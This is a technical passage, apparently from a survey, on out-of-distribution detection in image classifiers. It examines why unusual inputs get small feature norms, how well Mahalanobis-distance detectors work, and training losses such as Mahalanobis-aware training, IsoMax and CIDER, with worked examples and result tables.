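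That link also cannot explain every result. With the pretrained ConvNeXt, MD rejected most blank images in random colours, which have just as little texture as the grey ones it accepted. It also accepted many images of black-or-white noise, which are full of edges. MD may still have accepted the noise images because their feature vectors were short, but something other than a lack of variation must then have made them short.

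### Why strange inputs can shrink inside a network

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) give a more general explanation that covers noisy images as well as blank ones. They found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often approach one constant answer, usually close to the best answer the network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, the best such answer gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data.

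The pattern appeared on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions and both convolutional networks and transformers. Most of the unfamiliar inputs were altered or restyled versions of known classes, such as blurred photographs and sketches. Under OpenOOD's definitions, many of these count as in-distribution, so the evidence that the pattern holds for entirely new objects is less direct.

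Kang and colleagues looked for the cause by training networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, then testing them on rotated digits and noisy images. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a fixed vector, the bias. Training makes the weights respond mainly to a limited set of directions, and the representations of training images lie largely in those directions. The representations of altered images lay partly outside them, so the multiplication produced smaller values. This effect was clearest in the later layers and increased with the amount of rotation or noise.

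As the part that depends on the input shrinks, the biases account for more of the output. Kang and colleagues tested the extreme case by setting the representation at a late layer to zero and running the remaining layers. The output was close to the constant answer. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed the same trends on sketches and artistic renditions, as did small networks with and without normalization layers, which rescale activations.

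A version of the result has also been proved for simplified networks with two classes and very small training steps. In deep and wide networks of this type, each weight matrix responds almost only to a single direction. If an input's representation has little component along that direction at any layer, the final output is small. A classifier with many classes needs more than one direction, so the proof illustrates the mechanism but does not establish it for networks like SwinV2.

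Through this mechanism, many different strange inputs would end up with nearly the same features, which depend mostly on the biases. This would be a form of feature collapse, although Kang and colleagues do not use the term. But these features need not resemble those of any training class. If strange inputs collapse onto a separate point, a detector can reject them all if it scores that point as unusual.

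MD sometimes fails that condition because the point can lie in the region around zero that MD accepts. The classifier's output can still reveal the problem, because the top probability falls as the output approaches the constant answer. This matches the ConvNeXt results, where maximum softmax probability rejected every black image that MD accepted.

Some strange inputs instead produce representations with larger norms than ordinary inputs do. Kang and colleagues found this with adversarially altered digits, perhaps because the alteration pushes the input towards directions that the weights amplify. In a network that predicted age from photographs of faces, blurring reduced the norm, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, increased it. The network also predicted higher ages for the noisy faces, and Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign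 of wrinkles.

### Do OOD inputs generally have smaller norms?

Researchers disagree about how far this shrinkage extends. *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out of Distribution Detection* (Park, 2023) reports that training gives ID images larger feature norms than OOD images, even when weight decay reduces the norms overall. *T2FNorm* (2023) makes the same general claim and links it to ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. On this account, a positive activation means the network has detected a familiar pattern, so an image without familiar patterns has more zeros and a shorter feature vector.

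*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) also uses larger norms as a sign of ID inputs, but warns that unrecognisable or adversarial images can activate a network's filters too. Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues still treat feature magnitude as one of two common OOD signals, alongside output uncertainty, in *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

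Müller and Hein reject the general claim that OOD inputs have smaller norms than ID inputs, and attribute Park's results mostly to simple networks and very long training. In the publicly available ImageNet networks they measured, with or without pretraining on a larger dataset, natural OOD photographs often had larger norms than ID images. Only far-OOD data such as noise tended to have smaller norms.

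The two sides disagree much less if the answer depends on both the network and the type of OOD input. Both expect small norms for inputs with few familiar patterns, but they differ on photographs of unfamiliar objects, which can contain many familiar edges, textures and parts. For example, a gramophone has wood grain and curved metal, even though no training class is a gramophone.

The disagreement matters in practice because a detector that uses the feature norm as its score rejects inputs with short feature vectors, while MD tends to accept them on most of the networks that Müller and Hein examined. MD would therefore be at a disadvantage on all kinds of OOD data if OOD inputs generally had smaller norms, but mostly just on noise and blank images if only those inputs did.

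### Can ID features predict whether MD will work?

Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the training features that predict MD's performance on a network before anyone tests it on OOD images. Their ICML 2026 study covers more than 20 pretrained image transformers, with ImageNet-1K as the ID data and five sets of OOD photographs. Accuracy was a poor predictor, since even a network more than ten points more accurate than another did not reliably detect OOD images better. Two geometric properties together predicted performance better than accuracy did.

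Local intrinsic dimension measures how many directions the features spread in around a typical point. On a line, doubling the search radius around a point finds about twice as many neighbours. On a flat sheet it finds four times as many, and in m dimensions 2ᵐ times as many. A network may have 768 features, yet the points near any given image may spread in far fewer directions. The estimate for one image uses the distances r₁ to r₅₀ to its 50 nearest neighbours:

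m = −1 / (average of log(rⱼ/r₅₀))

In higher dimensions, most neighbours lie near the outer edge of the search region. The ratios are then close to 1 and their logarithms are close to 0, so m is large. Janiak and colleagues average the estimate over the dataset.

The within-class eigenvalue slope, s, measures how unevenly the shared covariance C distributes its variance. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of C's eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest. Its steepness, |s|, is the typical drop in the logarithm from one eigenvalue to the next. With a steepness of 0.01, each eigenvalue is about 1% smaller than the one before, and over 768 directions the variance falls by a factor of about 2,100. A steep slope means that members of a class vary mostly along a few directions.

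Networks with a lower product m|s| tended to have lower MD error rates. Janiak and colleagues report a rank correlation of about −0.85 in their conference slides, so sorting the networks by m|s| gives much the same order as sorting them by error rate. The correlation is probably negative because they used the slope s, which is negative, instead of its steepness |s|.

Janiak and colleagues first explain the product as a trade-off. If the features spread in few local directions, the classes must be compact for detection to work, but if they spread in many directions, an OOD input has more ways to deviate. This explains why one property alone may not be enough, but not why a lower product should be better, because they also treat a steep slope as a sign of compact classes.

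Their later analysis gives a clearer reason. It writes the Mahalanobis distance as a size multiplied by a stretch:

D = ‖δ‖² × ∑ pᵢ/λᵢ

Here δ is the input's deviation from the class mean, and pᵢ is the share of δ's squared length along direction i. When the slope is steep, the eigenvalues are far apart, so deviations of equal length can have very different Mahalanobis distances, even among ID images. The threshold then has to be more lenient to accept 95% of ID images, so more OOD inputs can pass.

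This account is only partial. Janiak and colleagues measured how much the logarithm of the distance varies among ID images, and tried to predict it from the local dimension, the slope and the slope's departure from a straight line. They did this within each network while rescaling its feature norms. The median rank correlation was only 0.54, even though they fitted the weights of the three quantities separately for each network. They describe the simple product as a lossy summary.

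A correlation across networks can help someone choose among them without any OOD images, but it doesn't show that lowering the product in a given network would improve its detector. The networks also differ in pretraining data, training objective and size, any of which could affect both the geometry and the error rate. Several belong to the same family, so they are not independent evidence. Janiak and colleagues also chose the product after comparing many measures, which tends to make the chosen one look better than it would on new networks.

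Their results show that the relationship can change within one network. When they rescaled the feature norms and used the product to choose a setting, their rule chose a setting at a peak of the product for some networks and at a trough for others. The correlation also provides little evidence about black squares or random noise, since all five OOD sets consist of natural photographs. A network with a low product could still map a blank image to a short feature vector and accept it.

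## How does Mahalanobis-aware training work, and what did it achieve?

Developers can train a network to suit a Mahalanobis detector rather than look for one whose features already do. *Mahalanobis-Aware Training for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mclaughlin, Matterer and Yee, 2023) adds a second loss, computed from Mahalanobis distances, to ordinary classifier training. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, RMD accepted 18% of far-OOD images on the resulting network, about half as many as on an ordinary one. The improvement on near-OOD images was small. The far-OOD improvement is probably real, but it comes from a single short experiment. The training is also meant to make the features more Gaussian, but that effect does not follow directly from the loss.

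### One training step

Normally, training comes first and the Gaussians are a later addition. Mahalanobis-aware training keeps a running fit of the Gaussians and uses it for every batch of images:

1. Run the batch through the network, and keep each image's feature vector z and its ordinary logits.
2. Compute the class means and the shared within-class covariance from the batch, and shrink the covariance towards a multiple of the identity matrix.
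3. Blend these batch estimates, μ̂ₖ and Ĉ, into moving averages: μₖ ← βμₖ + (1 − β)μ̂ₖ and C ← βC + (1 − β)Ĉ, where β lies between 0 and 1.
4. Compute the distance Dₖ from each image to each class mean, and convert the distances into class probabilities.
5. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Do this once with the ordinary softmax probabilities (L_base) and once with the probabilities from step 4 (L_maha).
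6. Adjust the network's weights to reduce L = (1 − α) L_base + α L_maha.

The setting α controls the balance, and α = 0 gives ordinary training. After training, RMD scores the test inputs. Mclaughlin and colleagues do not say whether they shrink the covariance before or after averaging it, so steps 2 and 3 show one reading of the method.

Both techniques are necessary because a single batch is too small for a good covariance estimate. A ResNet-18 has 512 final features, and Zhang and colleagues train it on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images. Subtracting ten class means from 128 feature vectors leaves at most 118 independent deviations. The batch therefore has no within-class variation in at least 394 of the 512 directions, so its covariance cannot be inverted without shrinkage. The moving average draws on many more images than the computer processes at once, which Mclaughlin and colleagues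 present as a way to use the method with limited computing power.

The paper does not give a value for β. With β = 0.9, the latest ten batches carry about 65% of the weight. A higher value averages over more images, but the older images went through an earlier version of the network, so their features are out of date.

### From distances to probabilities

Step 4 applies Bayes' rule to the fitted Gaussians. With πₖ again the share of the data in class k, this gives

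P(k | x) = πₖ exp(−Dₖ/2) / ∑ⱼ πⱼ exp(−Dⱼ/2).

This is a softmax over −Dₖ/2 + log πₖ. *Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis Revisited* (Tezekbayev, Takhanov and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for networks that end in a Gaussian classifier. CIFAR-10's classes are equally common, so the class shares πₖ cancel. If there were only two classes, at distances 4 and 10 from an image, the nearer one would get a probability of 95%.

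The formula that Mclaughlin and colleagues print is different:

exp(Dₖ) / exp(∑ⱼ Dⱼ)

It lacks the minus sign and the factor of one half, and its denominator is the exponential of a sum where it should be a sum of exponentials. In the example, it gives the nearer class a probability of 0.005% and the farther one 1.8%, so the farther class is ranked as more likely and the probabilities do not add up to one. The resulting loss for an image is the sum of its distances to all the wrong class means, so minimizing it would pull the image towards every class except its own. A network trained this way would be unlikely to classify CIFAR-10 well, so the formula is almost certainly a misprint. Mclaughlin and colleagues give no link to code that could confirm this.

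### Results on CIFAR-10

Mclaughlin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, following the setup of the 2022 version of OpenOOD, and used CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD set. The far-OOD figures are averages over SVHN, Places365, Textures and two more sets of scene photographs, iSUN and LSUN. The first five rows of the table are post-hoc scores.

| Detector | Far-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD AUROC |
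|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 50.91% | 61.25% | 90.62% | 89.67% |
| Energy score | 40.97% | 51.30% | 89.10% | 86.24% |
| Nearest neighbour | 37.10% | 52.31% | 94.47% | 89.67% |
| ViM | 27.50% | 55.25% | 95.66% | 87.66% |
| RMD | 36.58% | 51.54% | 93.80% | 89.01% |
| RMD with Mahalanobis-aware training | 17.79% | 49.53% | 96.76% | 90.43% |

In the headline result, the new training cuts RMD's far-OOD false positives by more than 50%. The cut is about 35% relative to ViM, the best far-OOD baseline. Out of 1,000 far-OOD images, RMD would accept 178 with the new training and 366 without it, while ViM would accept 275.

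On near-OOD images, the new detector's FPR95 was only 2 points lower than RMD's and 1.8 points lower than the energy score's. It still accepted about half of the CIFAR-100 images.

Classification accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, that means about 530 mistakes instead of 480. Many systems could accept this loss in exchange for halving the far-OOD errors.

Mclaughlin and colleagues report that their method consistently beat the baseline as they varied α. This makes it less likely that the gain comes from a lucky choice of α, though they do not explain how they chose the value used for the main results.

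The comparison leaves out the most similar methods, because none of the five baselines changes how the network is trained. In version 1.5 of OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues tested LogitNorm, which normalizes the logits during training. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of 96.7% on far-OOD data and 92.3% on near-OOD data. Another change to the loss can therefore give AUROCs in the same range as Mahalanobis-aware training, but the averages cover different OOD sets, so they don't show which method is better.

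The choice of far-OOD sets also limits the result, because they leave out handwritten digits, plain colours and random noise. Kim and Yoon later found that MD accepted 98% of handwritten digits with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Plain colours and random noise expose the failures of Mahalanobis detectors most clearly.

LSUN may be a problem for a different reason. Zhang and colleagues exclude LSUN-R, a resized version, because obvious artifacts in its images make detection trivial. Mclaughlin and colleagues do not say which version they used. They also do not report separate results for the five sets, so a single set whose FPR95 fell from 95% to 1% could in principle account for the whole improvement in the average.

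### Could chance explain the gains?

Two networks trained in the same way differ slightly because training involves randomness. Mclaughlin and colleagues report one figure per method and no measure of this variation. Zhang and colleagues trained three ordinary ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, and their results give an idea of how large the variation usually is.

| Measure | Change with Mahalanobis-aware training | Standard deviation over three ordinary networks |
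|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.5 points | 0.30 points |
| RMD, far-OOD AUROC | +2.96 points | 0.21 points |
| RMD, AUROC on CIFAR-100 | +1.42 points | 0.35 points |

The last standard deviation comes from *WeiPer* (2024), which tested a different detector on three ResNet-18 networks supplied by OpenOOD. Both AUROC gains are several times larger than the usual variation, so they are probably not due to chance, unless the new training makes results much more variable. The drop in accuracy is small enough that it could be due to chance.

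The 2-point improvement in near-OOD FPR95 is weak evidence of better near-OOD detection, because it comes from a single run. In *WeiPer*, RMD's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. That figure probably follows the convention of OpenOOD v1.5, in which OOD is the positive class, so it does not carry over directly. *WeiPer* reports an FPR95 of 27% for MD on handwritten digits, while Kim and Yoon report 98% with the same architecture, yet the AUROCs are much closer, at 90% and 87%. Reversing the convention would produce this kind of gap, because a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts nearly all the digits, while one that rejects 95% of the digits also rejects about a quarter of the ID images.

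### What the added loss rewards

Mclaughlin and colleagues describe their key insight as promoting the likelihood of ID data throughout training. This suggests a loss that pulls each image's features towards the mean of its class. The loss they use does not do this directly, as a short analysis that is not in their paper shows. For an image of class y,

L_maha = −log P(y | x) = log ∑ⱼ (πⱼ/π_y) exp((D_y − Dⱼ)/2).

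The loss depends only on differences between distances. As in the earlier derivation of the softmax, the term zᵀC⁻¹z cancels from these differences:

D_y − Dⱼ = 2(μⱼ − μ_y)ᵀC⁻¹z + μ_yᵀC⁻¹μ_y − μⱼᵀC⁻¹μⱼ

The result is linear in z, so L_maha is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier with weights C⁻¹μₖ. It contains no penalty on the distance to the correct class mean.

In the earlier two-class example, where A has mean (3, 0), B has mean (−3, 0) and C is the identity matrix, the added loss for a member of class A is log(1 + exp(−6z₁)).

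| Features of a member of A | Distance to the mean of A | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 0.0025 |
| (3, 0), the mean | 0 | 0.000000015 |
| (3, 10) | 100 | 0.000000015 |
| (6, 0) | 9 | practically zero |

The loss is the same at (3, 10) as at the class mean, and it is lowest at (6, 0), three standard deviations beyond the mean. Once the classifier is confident, the loss is so close to zero everywhere that it hardly moves the features.

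Wan, Zhong and colleagues (2018) had already noted this limitation in *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification*. With a classification loss based on Gaussians, an image can lie far from its class mean and still get the right label, as long as it is farther from the other means. They therefore added an explicit likelihood term to the loss.

An experiment by Tezekbayev and colleagues shows how little the classification loss constrains the Gaussians. They trained a small network on synthetic data with three classes, using a Gaussian classifier with trainable means and a trainable covariance as the final layer. Cross-entropy training gave 99.6% test accuracy, but the learned means ended up near the point where the decision boundaries meet, away from the feature clusters they were meant to describe.

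### How training could still tighten the classes

Mahalanobis-aware training computes the class means by averaging the features, so the means cannot drift away from them. This lets the loss tighten the classes indirectly. The classifier's weights are C⁻¹μₖ, so reducing the within-class variance increases the differences between the logits. In the two-class example, cutting the variance of the first feature from 1 to 0.25 changes the loss from log(1 + exp(−6z₁)) to log(1 + exp(−24z₁)), which is lower for every member of A on the correct side of the boundary. Moving the class means apart can have the same effect, so training won't necessarily tighten the classes.

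The loss can use this route more directly if the training algorithm accounts for how the means and covariance change with the features, rather than treating them as fixed during each weight update. Mclaughlin and colleagues don't say which it does. If the means and covariance are fixed, each step is exactly a step of training a linear classifier, and any tightening has to build up over many steps. Even if they are not fixed, β = 0.9 would mean that the current batch contributes only a tenth of each average.

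The tie works only along directions that separate the classes. In the example, the second feature has no effect on the loss, whatever its variance. For CIFAR-10, the loss and RMD depend on the same linear combinations of the features, of which there are at most nine.

This overlap suggests a simpler explanation for the improvement. The logits of a Gaussian classifier determine the RMD score of Ren and colleagues. Ordinary training optimizes the network's own last layer instead of this classifier, whereas L_maha optimizes the classifier directly. Mahalanobis-aware training may therefore help because the loss and the test score use the same directions, even if the features do not become more Gaussian. This is still a hypothesis, since a better classifier of known classes does not always reject unknown ones more reliably.

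Training might also reduce errors from estimating the class means, by keeping features closer to those means. Each mean is estimated from a limited number of images, so the estimated means differ slightly even along directions in which the true means coincide. These differences add random errors to the logits, and the errors are larger for images far from their class mean. If training does reduce these errors, part of its benefit would come from reducing the same noise that shrinkage and averaging are supposed to remove.

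### What a rise in likelihood shows

Mclaughlin and colleagues also plotted the Gaussian log-likelihood of the training data against α, and they report that the added loss had the intended effect. This is weak evidence that the features became more Gaussian. Suppose the Gaussians are the standard fit to the training features, without shrinkage. The average distance from a training image to its own class mean is then always d, the number of features, so the average log-likelihood within the classes is

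−½ (d log 2π + log |C| + d).

Only |C|, the determinant of the shared covariance, can change. The likelihood therefore measures how small a volume the classes occupy, whatever their shape. Features with much heavier tails than a Gaussian would have the same average likelihood as Gaussian features with the same covariance.

Shrinking the features is enough to raise the likelihood. Halving all 512 features would add about 355 to the average log-likelihood, but MD, RMD and L_maha would stay the same because the fitted means and covariance would shrink along with the features. Halving the within-class spread in only the nine directions that separate the classes would add about 6, although that change could matter much more for detection.

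L_maha therefore does not by itself favour features with a higher likelihood. The rise may reflect tighter classes or shorter feature vectors. A linear classifier can often lower its loss by making the feature vectors longer, and giving the ordinary loss less weight could weaken that pressure. Reporting feature norms would help separate the two explanations. Quantile plots like those of Müller and Hein would test whether the features have a Gaussian shape.

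A model can even reach a high likelihood and still classify poorly. In *Simplex Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis*, Bolatov, Tezekbayev and Assylbekov (2026) trained a small network to maximize the likelihood directly, using moving averages of the class means and covariance like those in Mahalanobis-aware training. On synthetic data with three classes, two merged and the determinant of the covariance fell to about 10⁻⁸. Test accuracy was 66.6%, about what a classifier achieves if it cannot distinguish two of three equally common classes.

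Mahalanobis-aware training is partly protected against this failure because it uses cross-entropy, which rises when two classes merge. The cancellation that stops the loss from pulling features towards their means also stops it from rewarding tight clusters that do not help separate the classes.

### Which experiments are missing?

The most useful missing experiment is to test plain MD on the retrained network. RMD does not use most of the 512 directions, so improvements there cannot help it, whereas MD uses them all. If training makes the features more Gaussian in all directions, MD should improve too, but if it only improves the directions that separate the classes, MD may gain much less. The comparison would need several training runs, because MD's near-OOD AUROC had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across the three ordinary networks of Zhang and colleagues, compared with 0.3 for RMD.

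Running ViM and the nearest-neighbour score on the retrained network would help for a similar reason. Mclaughlin and colleagues use these scores only as baselines for their detector, so it is unclear whether the new features improve detection in general or mainly suit RMD.

They also did not test the parts of the recipe separately. One control would be to replace the Gaussian classifier with a second ordinary linear layer and keep everything else the same. By the cancellation argument, the two versions differ only in whether the weights are tied to the class means and covariance, so any difference in detection would show the effect of tying them. Training without shrinkage, or with different values of β, would show how much the noise reduction contributes.

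All the results come from one architecture and one training set with ten classes, and Mclaughlin and colleagues name larger datasets as future work. The moving averages could become a problem at that scale. A CIFAR-10 batch of 128 images contains about 13 images per class, but a random batch of 256 images from ImageNet-1K would contain no images from about 77% of the classes, so the means for those classes could not be updated in that step. The averages would then have to include features from much earlier in training, which are more out of date. No other group appears to have replicated the method or tried it on a larger dataset since Mclaughlin and colleagues published it in the AAAI Symposium Series in January 2024.

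## Which other losses group features tightly by class?

Several losses pull features towards class centres more directly than Mahalanobis-aware training does. Some model each class as a Gaussian, and others turn distances into class probabilities. The most recent place features on a sphere and group them around one or more centres per class. On CIFAR-100, such training has cut far-OOD error rates by more than half compared with an ordinary network scored by maximum softmax probability. Tighter classes seem to explain only part of that gain.

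### What cross-entropy leaves free

Like the loss in Mahalanobis-aware training, ordinary cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits. It decreases as the correct class's logit rises relative to the others, even if this moves an image's features further from their class mean.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, worked out where in feature space the loss is constant. For an ordinary softmax classifier, these regions are approximately flat planes between the correct class and its closest competitor. An image can lie anywhere on such a plane without increasing the loss, so the loss doesn't control how densely a class fills the space. They also studied Gaussian versions in which classes have different variances, and found that features spread out more thinly as the loss approaches zero. Real features remain at finite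 distances, partly because batch normalization rescales them and partly because the squared distance grows only with the logarithm of the loss.

Ordinary training can still produce fairly compact classes, but the loss does not require them.

### Gaussian losses and fixed centres

Wan and colleagues' remedy, the large-margin Gaussian mixture loss, adds a likelihood term to a Gaussian classification loss. For an image of class y, the total is

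L = L_cls + λ (½D_y + ½ log|C_y|).

Each class has its own trainable mean and diagonal covariance C_y, and D_y is the Mahalanobis distance to the correct class's mean. The logarithm stops the network from lowering the distance just by increasing the covariance. Wan and colleagues set λ to 0.1.

In the earlier two-class example, class A has mean (3, 0) and the covariance is the identity matrix. For an image from class A with features at (3, 10), the classification loss is 0.000000015. The likelihood term adds 0.1 × 50 = 5, so almost all of the image's loss now comes from its distance to the mean. At (6, 0), the classification loss is even lower than at the mean, but the likelihood term adds 0.45.

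The "large margin" also changes the classification part, by multiplying the distance to the correct class by 1 + α during training. An image then has to be clearly closer to its own class mean than to any other. α was 0.3 for CIFAR-10 but only 0.01 for ImageNet, because large margins are hard to satisfy with many classes.

If every covariance is the identity matrix, the likelihood term equals the older centre loss (half the squared Euclidean distance to the class mean) plus a constant. A later version, *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification* (2020), uses the likelihood under the whole mixture instead. That term is small when an image lies near any class centre, so only the classification loss pushes the image towards the correct one.

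The centre loss can't be used alone. If the centres follow the features, the network can reach zero loss by sending everything to the zero vector. The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss of Pang and colleagues avoids this by fixing the centres before training:

L = ½‖z − μ_y*‖²

All the centres μ* have the same length, and the smallest angle between any two of them is as large as possible. For ten classes, every pair is about 96° apart. Despite the name, the distance is Euclidean. The loss has no softmax to cancel terms shared by all classes, so it pulls features towards their class's centre in every direction, including those that do not separate the classes.

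Pang and colleagues also criticise Wan and colleagues' loss function for spreading features out, but they analyse a formula that omits the likelihood term meant to prevent this.

These early results are mostly of historical interest for OOD detection. Wan and colleagues improved classification, cutting the error of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 from 6.4% to 5.0%, but they tested detection only on adversarially altered handwritten digits, using the Euclidean distance to the predicted class's mean. At the threshold where the false-alarm and miss rates were equal, both were 3.1%, compared with 10.2% for the centre loss and 37.7% for ordinary training. The ordinary network was at a disadvantage because it was scored by its top logit instead of a distance. An altered digit is still a digit, so the test shows little about detecting images of unfamiliar things.

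The main experiments of Pang and colleagues also concerned adversarial attacks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images was 92.7% with the fixed-centre loss and 92.9% with cross-entropy. Under a 50-step attack, accuracy was 24.8% with the fixed-centre loss and 3.6% with cross-entropy. Randomly placed fixed centres gave 18.4% under the same attack, so most of the gain did not depend on the optimal spacing. These experiments do not show whether the same features suit a Mahalanobis detector.

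### IsoMax: a softmax over distances

Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, kept the softmax but replaced the logits with distances. Their IsoMax loss gives each class a trainable centre pₖ, called a prototype, and computes

L = −log [exp(−E‖z − p_y‖) / ∑ⱼ exp(−E‖z − pⱼ‖)].

The factor E is 10 during training and 1 at test time. The large factor lets the network reach a low loss without large differences between distances. Removing it then makes the probabilities much less confident. The detector's score is the negative entropy of these probabilities, so it rejects inputs whose probability is spread over many classes.

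The distance is not squared. If it were, and the weights were equal, ‖z‖² would cancel and the classifier would again be linear. Without the square, the difference between two distances depends on the input's position in every direction. By the triangle inequality, an input can be closer to the correct prototype than to a rival one by at most the distance between the two prototypes, and it reaches this limit at the correct prototype. If the rival prototypes lie in at least two different directions from the correct one, the loss is lowest only at the correct prototype.

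With only two classes, there is a gap. The table places the prototypes at the two class means of the example.

| Point | Distance to A | Distance to B | Test-time probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), the mean of A | 0 | 6 | 99.8% |
| (0, 0), midway | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| (3, 10) | 10 | 11.7 | 84% |
| (30, 0) | 27 | 33 | 99.8% |

The ordinary softmax gave (3, 10) a probability above 99.9999%, so IsoMax detects an outlier that softmax missed. But IsoMax gives (30, 0) the same entropy as the mean of A, because the entropy depends only on differences between distances. MD would reject both points.

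The pull towards the prototype is also weak once an image is much closer to its own class's prototype than to any other. At (3, 10), the training loss is only about 0.00000006.

Results from 2020 for a ResNet-34 show a large gain on most tests. The figures are FPR95, and the ordinary network is scored by maximum softmax probability.

| Training data | OOD set | Ordinary training | IsoMax |
|---|---|---|---|
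| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (far) | 56.8% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (far) | 48.8% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet (near) | 53.6% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN (far) | 84.1% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (far) | 81.7% | 45.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet (near) | 81.5% | 49.4% |

IsoMax barely helped on house numbers with CIFAR-100. The LSUN and TinyImageNet images were resized copies, so resizing artifacts may inflate both methods' scores in those four rows.

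Macêdo and colleagues say that MD can't be used directly during training because the covariance matrix isn't differentiable. Wan and colleagues get around this with trainable covariances, and Mahalanobis-aware training does so with moving averages. *Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses* (Macêdo, 2022) presents two successors to IsoMax, IsoMax+ and DisMax, along with new detection scores, including one based on the smallest distance.

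### Contrastive losses and SSD+

Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping or recolouring, and trains a network to pull their features together and push those of other images away. Supervised contrastive learning treats all images of a class as copies of one another, so it groups features by class. Both versions scale the features to unit length, so the loss depends only on their directions.

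*SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) combines contrastive features with MD. Its basic method needs no labels. It splits the training features into clusters and measures an input's distance to the nearest one. Salehi and colleagues give a formula in which each cluster has its own covariance. Sehwag and colleagues preferred MD to Euclidean distance because high-variance directions dominate Euclidean distance but help least with detection, much as Kamoi and Kobayashi had found. The supervised version is usually called SSD+.

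For networks of this kind, detecting SVHN images after training on CIFAR-10 is now too easy to be informative. Salhab, Ameyed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence*, list a far-OOD AUROC of 99.6% for SSD and 99.9% for their own variant, which finds the clusters with a graph. Most later comparisons train on CIFAR-100, which is harder.

### CIDER: compactness and dispersion

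*How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022) argues that supervised contrastive learning leaves the classes too close together. Its example is a classifier trained on cats and dogs that is given a fox, whose features are likely to lie between those of the two classes. A wider angle between cats and dogs makes the fox easier to reject.

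Their loss, CIDER, has a term for each goal. Let z be an image's unit-length feature vector, μₖ the unit-length prototype of class k, and K the number of classes. The compactness term for an image of class y is

L_comp = −log [exp(z·μ_y/τ) / ∑ⱼ exp(z·μⱼ/τ)],

and the dispersion term is

L_dis = (1/K) ∑ᵢ log [(1/(K − 1)) ∑ exp(μᵢ·μⱼ/τ)], where the inner sum covers all j ≠ i.

Training minimizes L_dis + 2L_comp, with τ = 0.1. Each prototype is a moving average of its class's features, rescaled to unit length. The underlying model is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is the equivalent of a round Gaussian for points on a sphere.

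In a small example with two classes on a circle, prototype A points at 0° and prototype B at either 90° or 180°. With two classes, L_dis reduces to μ_A·μ_B/τ.

| | B at 90° | B at 180° |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion term | 0 | −10 |
| Compactness term, image of A at 30°, towards B | 0.025 | 0.00000003 |
| Compactness term, image of A exactly at A | 0.000045 | 0.000000002 |
| Compactness term, image of A at −45°, away from B | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |

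Moving the prototypes apart lowers the dispersion term by 10. With B at 90°, the compactness term is lower for an class A image 45° from its prototype, on the side away from B, than for one exactly on it. The term is still a cross-entropy loss, so it falls with distance from B as well as with closeness to A. It is lowest at the prototype itself only when B is at 180°. The same holds for more classes if all the prototypes are equally far apart and as widely spread as possible. The dispersion term therefore helps the compactness term group images closely around their prototypes.

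Ming and colleagues measured the resulting angles on CIFAR-10 test images. Separability here compares how close ID and OOD images are to their nearest prototype, and it is also converted to degrees.

| Training loss | Between class prototypes | Between image and own prototype | Separability, five-set average | Separability, CIFAR-100 (near-OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° | 7.1° |
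| Supervised contrastive | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° | 23.9° |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° | 31.4° |

Compared with cross-entropy, CIDER made the classes only about 3° tighter but moved their prototypes 20° further apart, and separability rose by 30°. This suggests that moving the classes apart matters more than tightening them, although the two changes were not tested separately.

An ablation on CIFAR-100 partly supports the same conclusion. The compactness term alone gave a mean far-OOD AUROC of 85.7%, and adding dispersion raised it to 87.7%. Dispersion alone performed close to chance, with an AUROC of 54.1% and a classification accuracy of 2%. The effect of adding dispersion to compactness varied by dataset, raising AUROC on LSUN from 85.8% to 96.3% but lowering it on Places365 from 79.6% to 73.4%.

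### Which detector suits these features?

Ming and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour score by default and also tested MD. The table gives FPR95 for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, averaged over the far-OOD datasets SVHN, Places365, LSUN, iSUN and Textures. The figures are from 2022, and newer methods have improved on them.

| Training loss | MD | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 67.16% (SSD+) | 60.22% |
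| CIDER | 44.39% | 46.89% |

MD was the worse detector on supervised contrastive features but the better one on CIDER's. This may be because CIDER's classes fit a Gaussian model better, though Ming and colleagues did not test this. With ordinary cross-entropy training, MD accepted 80.15% of the far-OOD images.

CIDER's gain with MD varied across datasets. About 60% of it came from LSUN, where FPR95 fell from 79% to 11%. On Places365, FPR95 rose from 78% to 80%.

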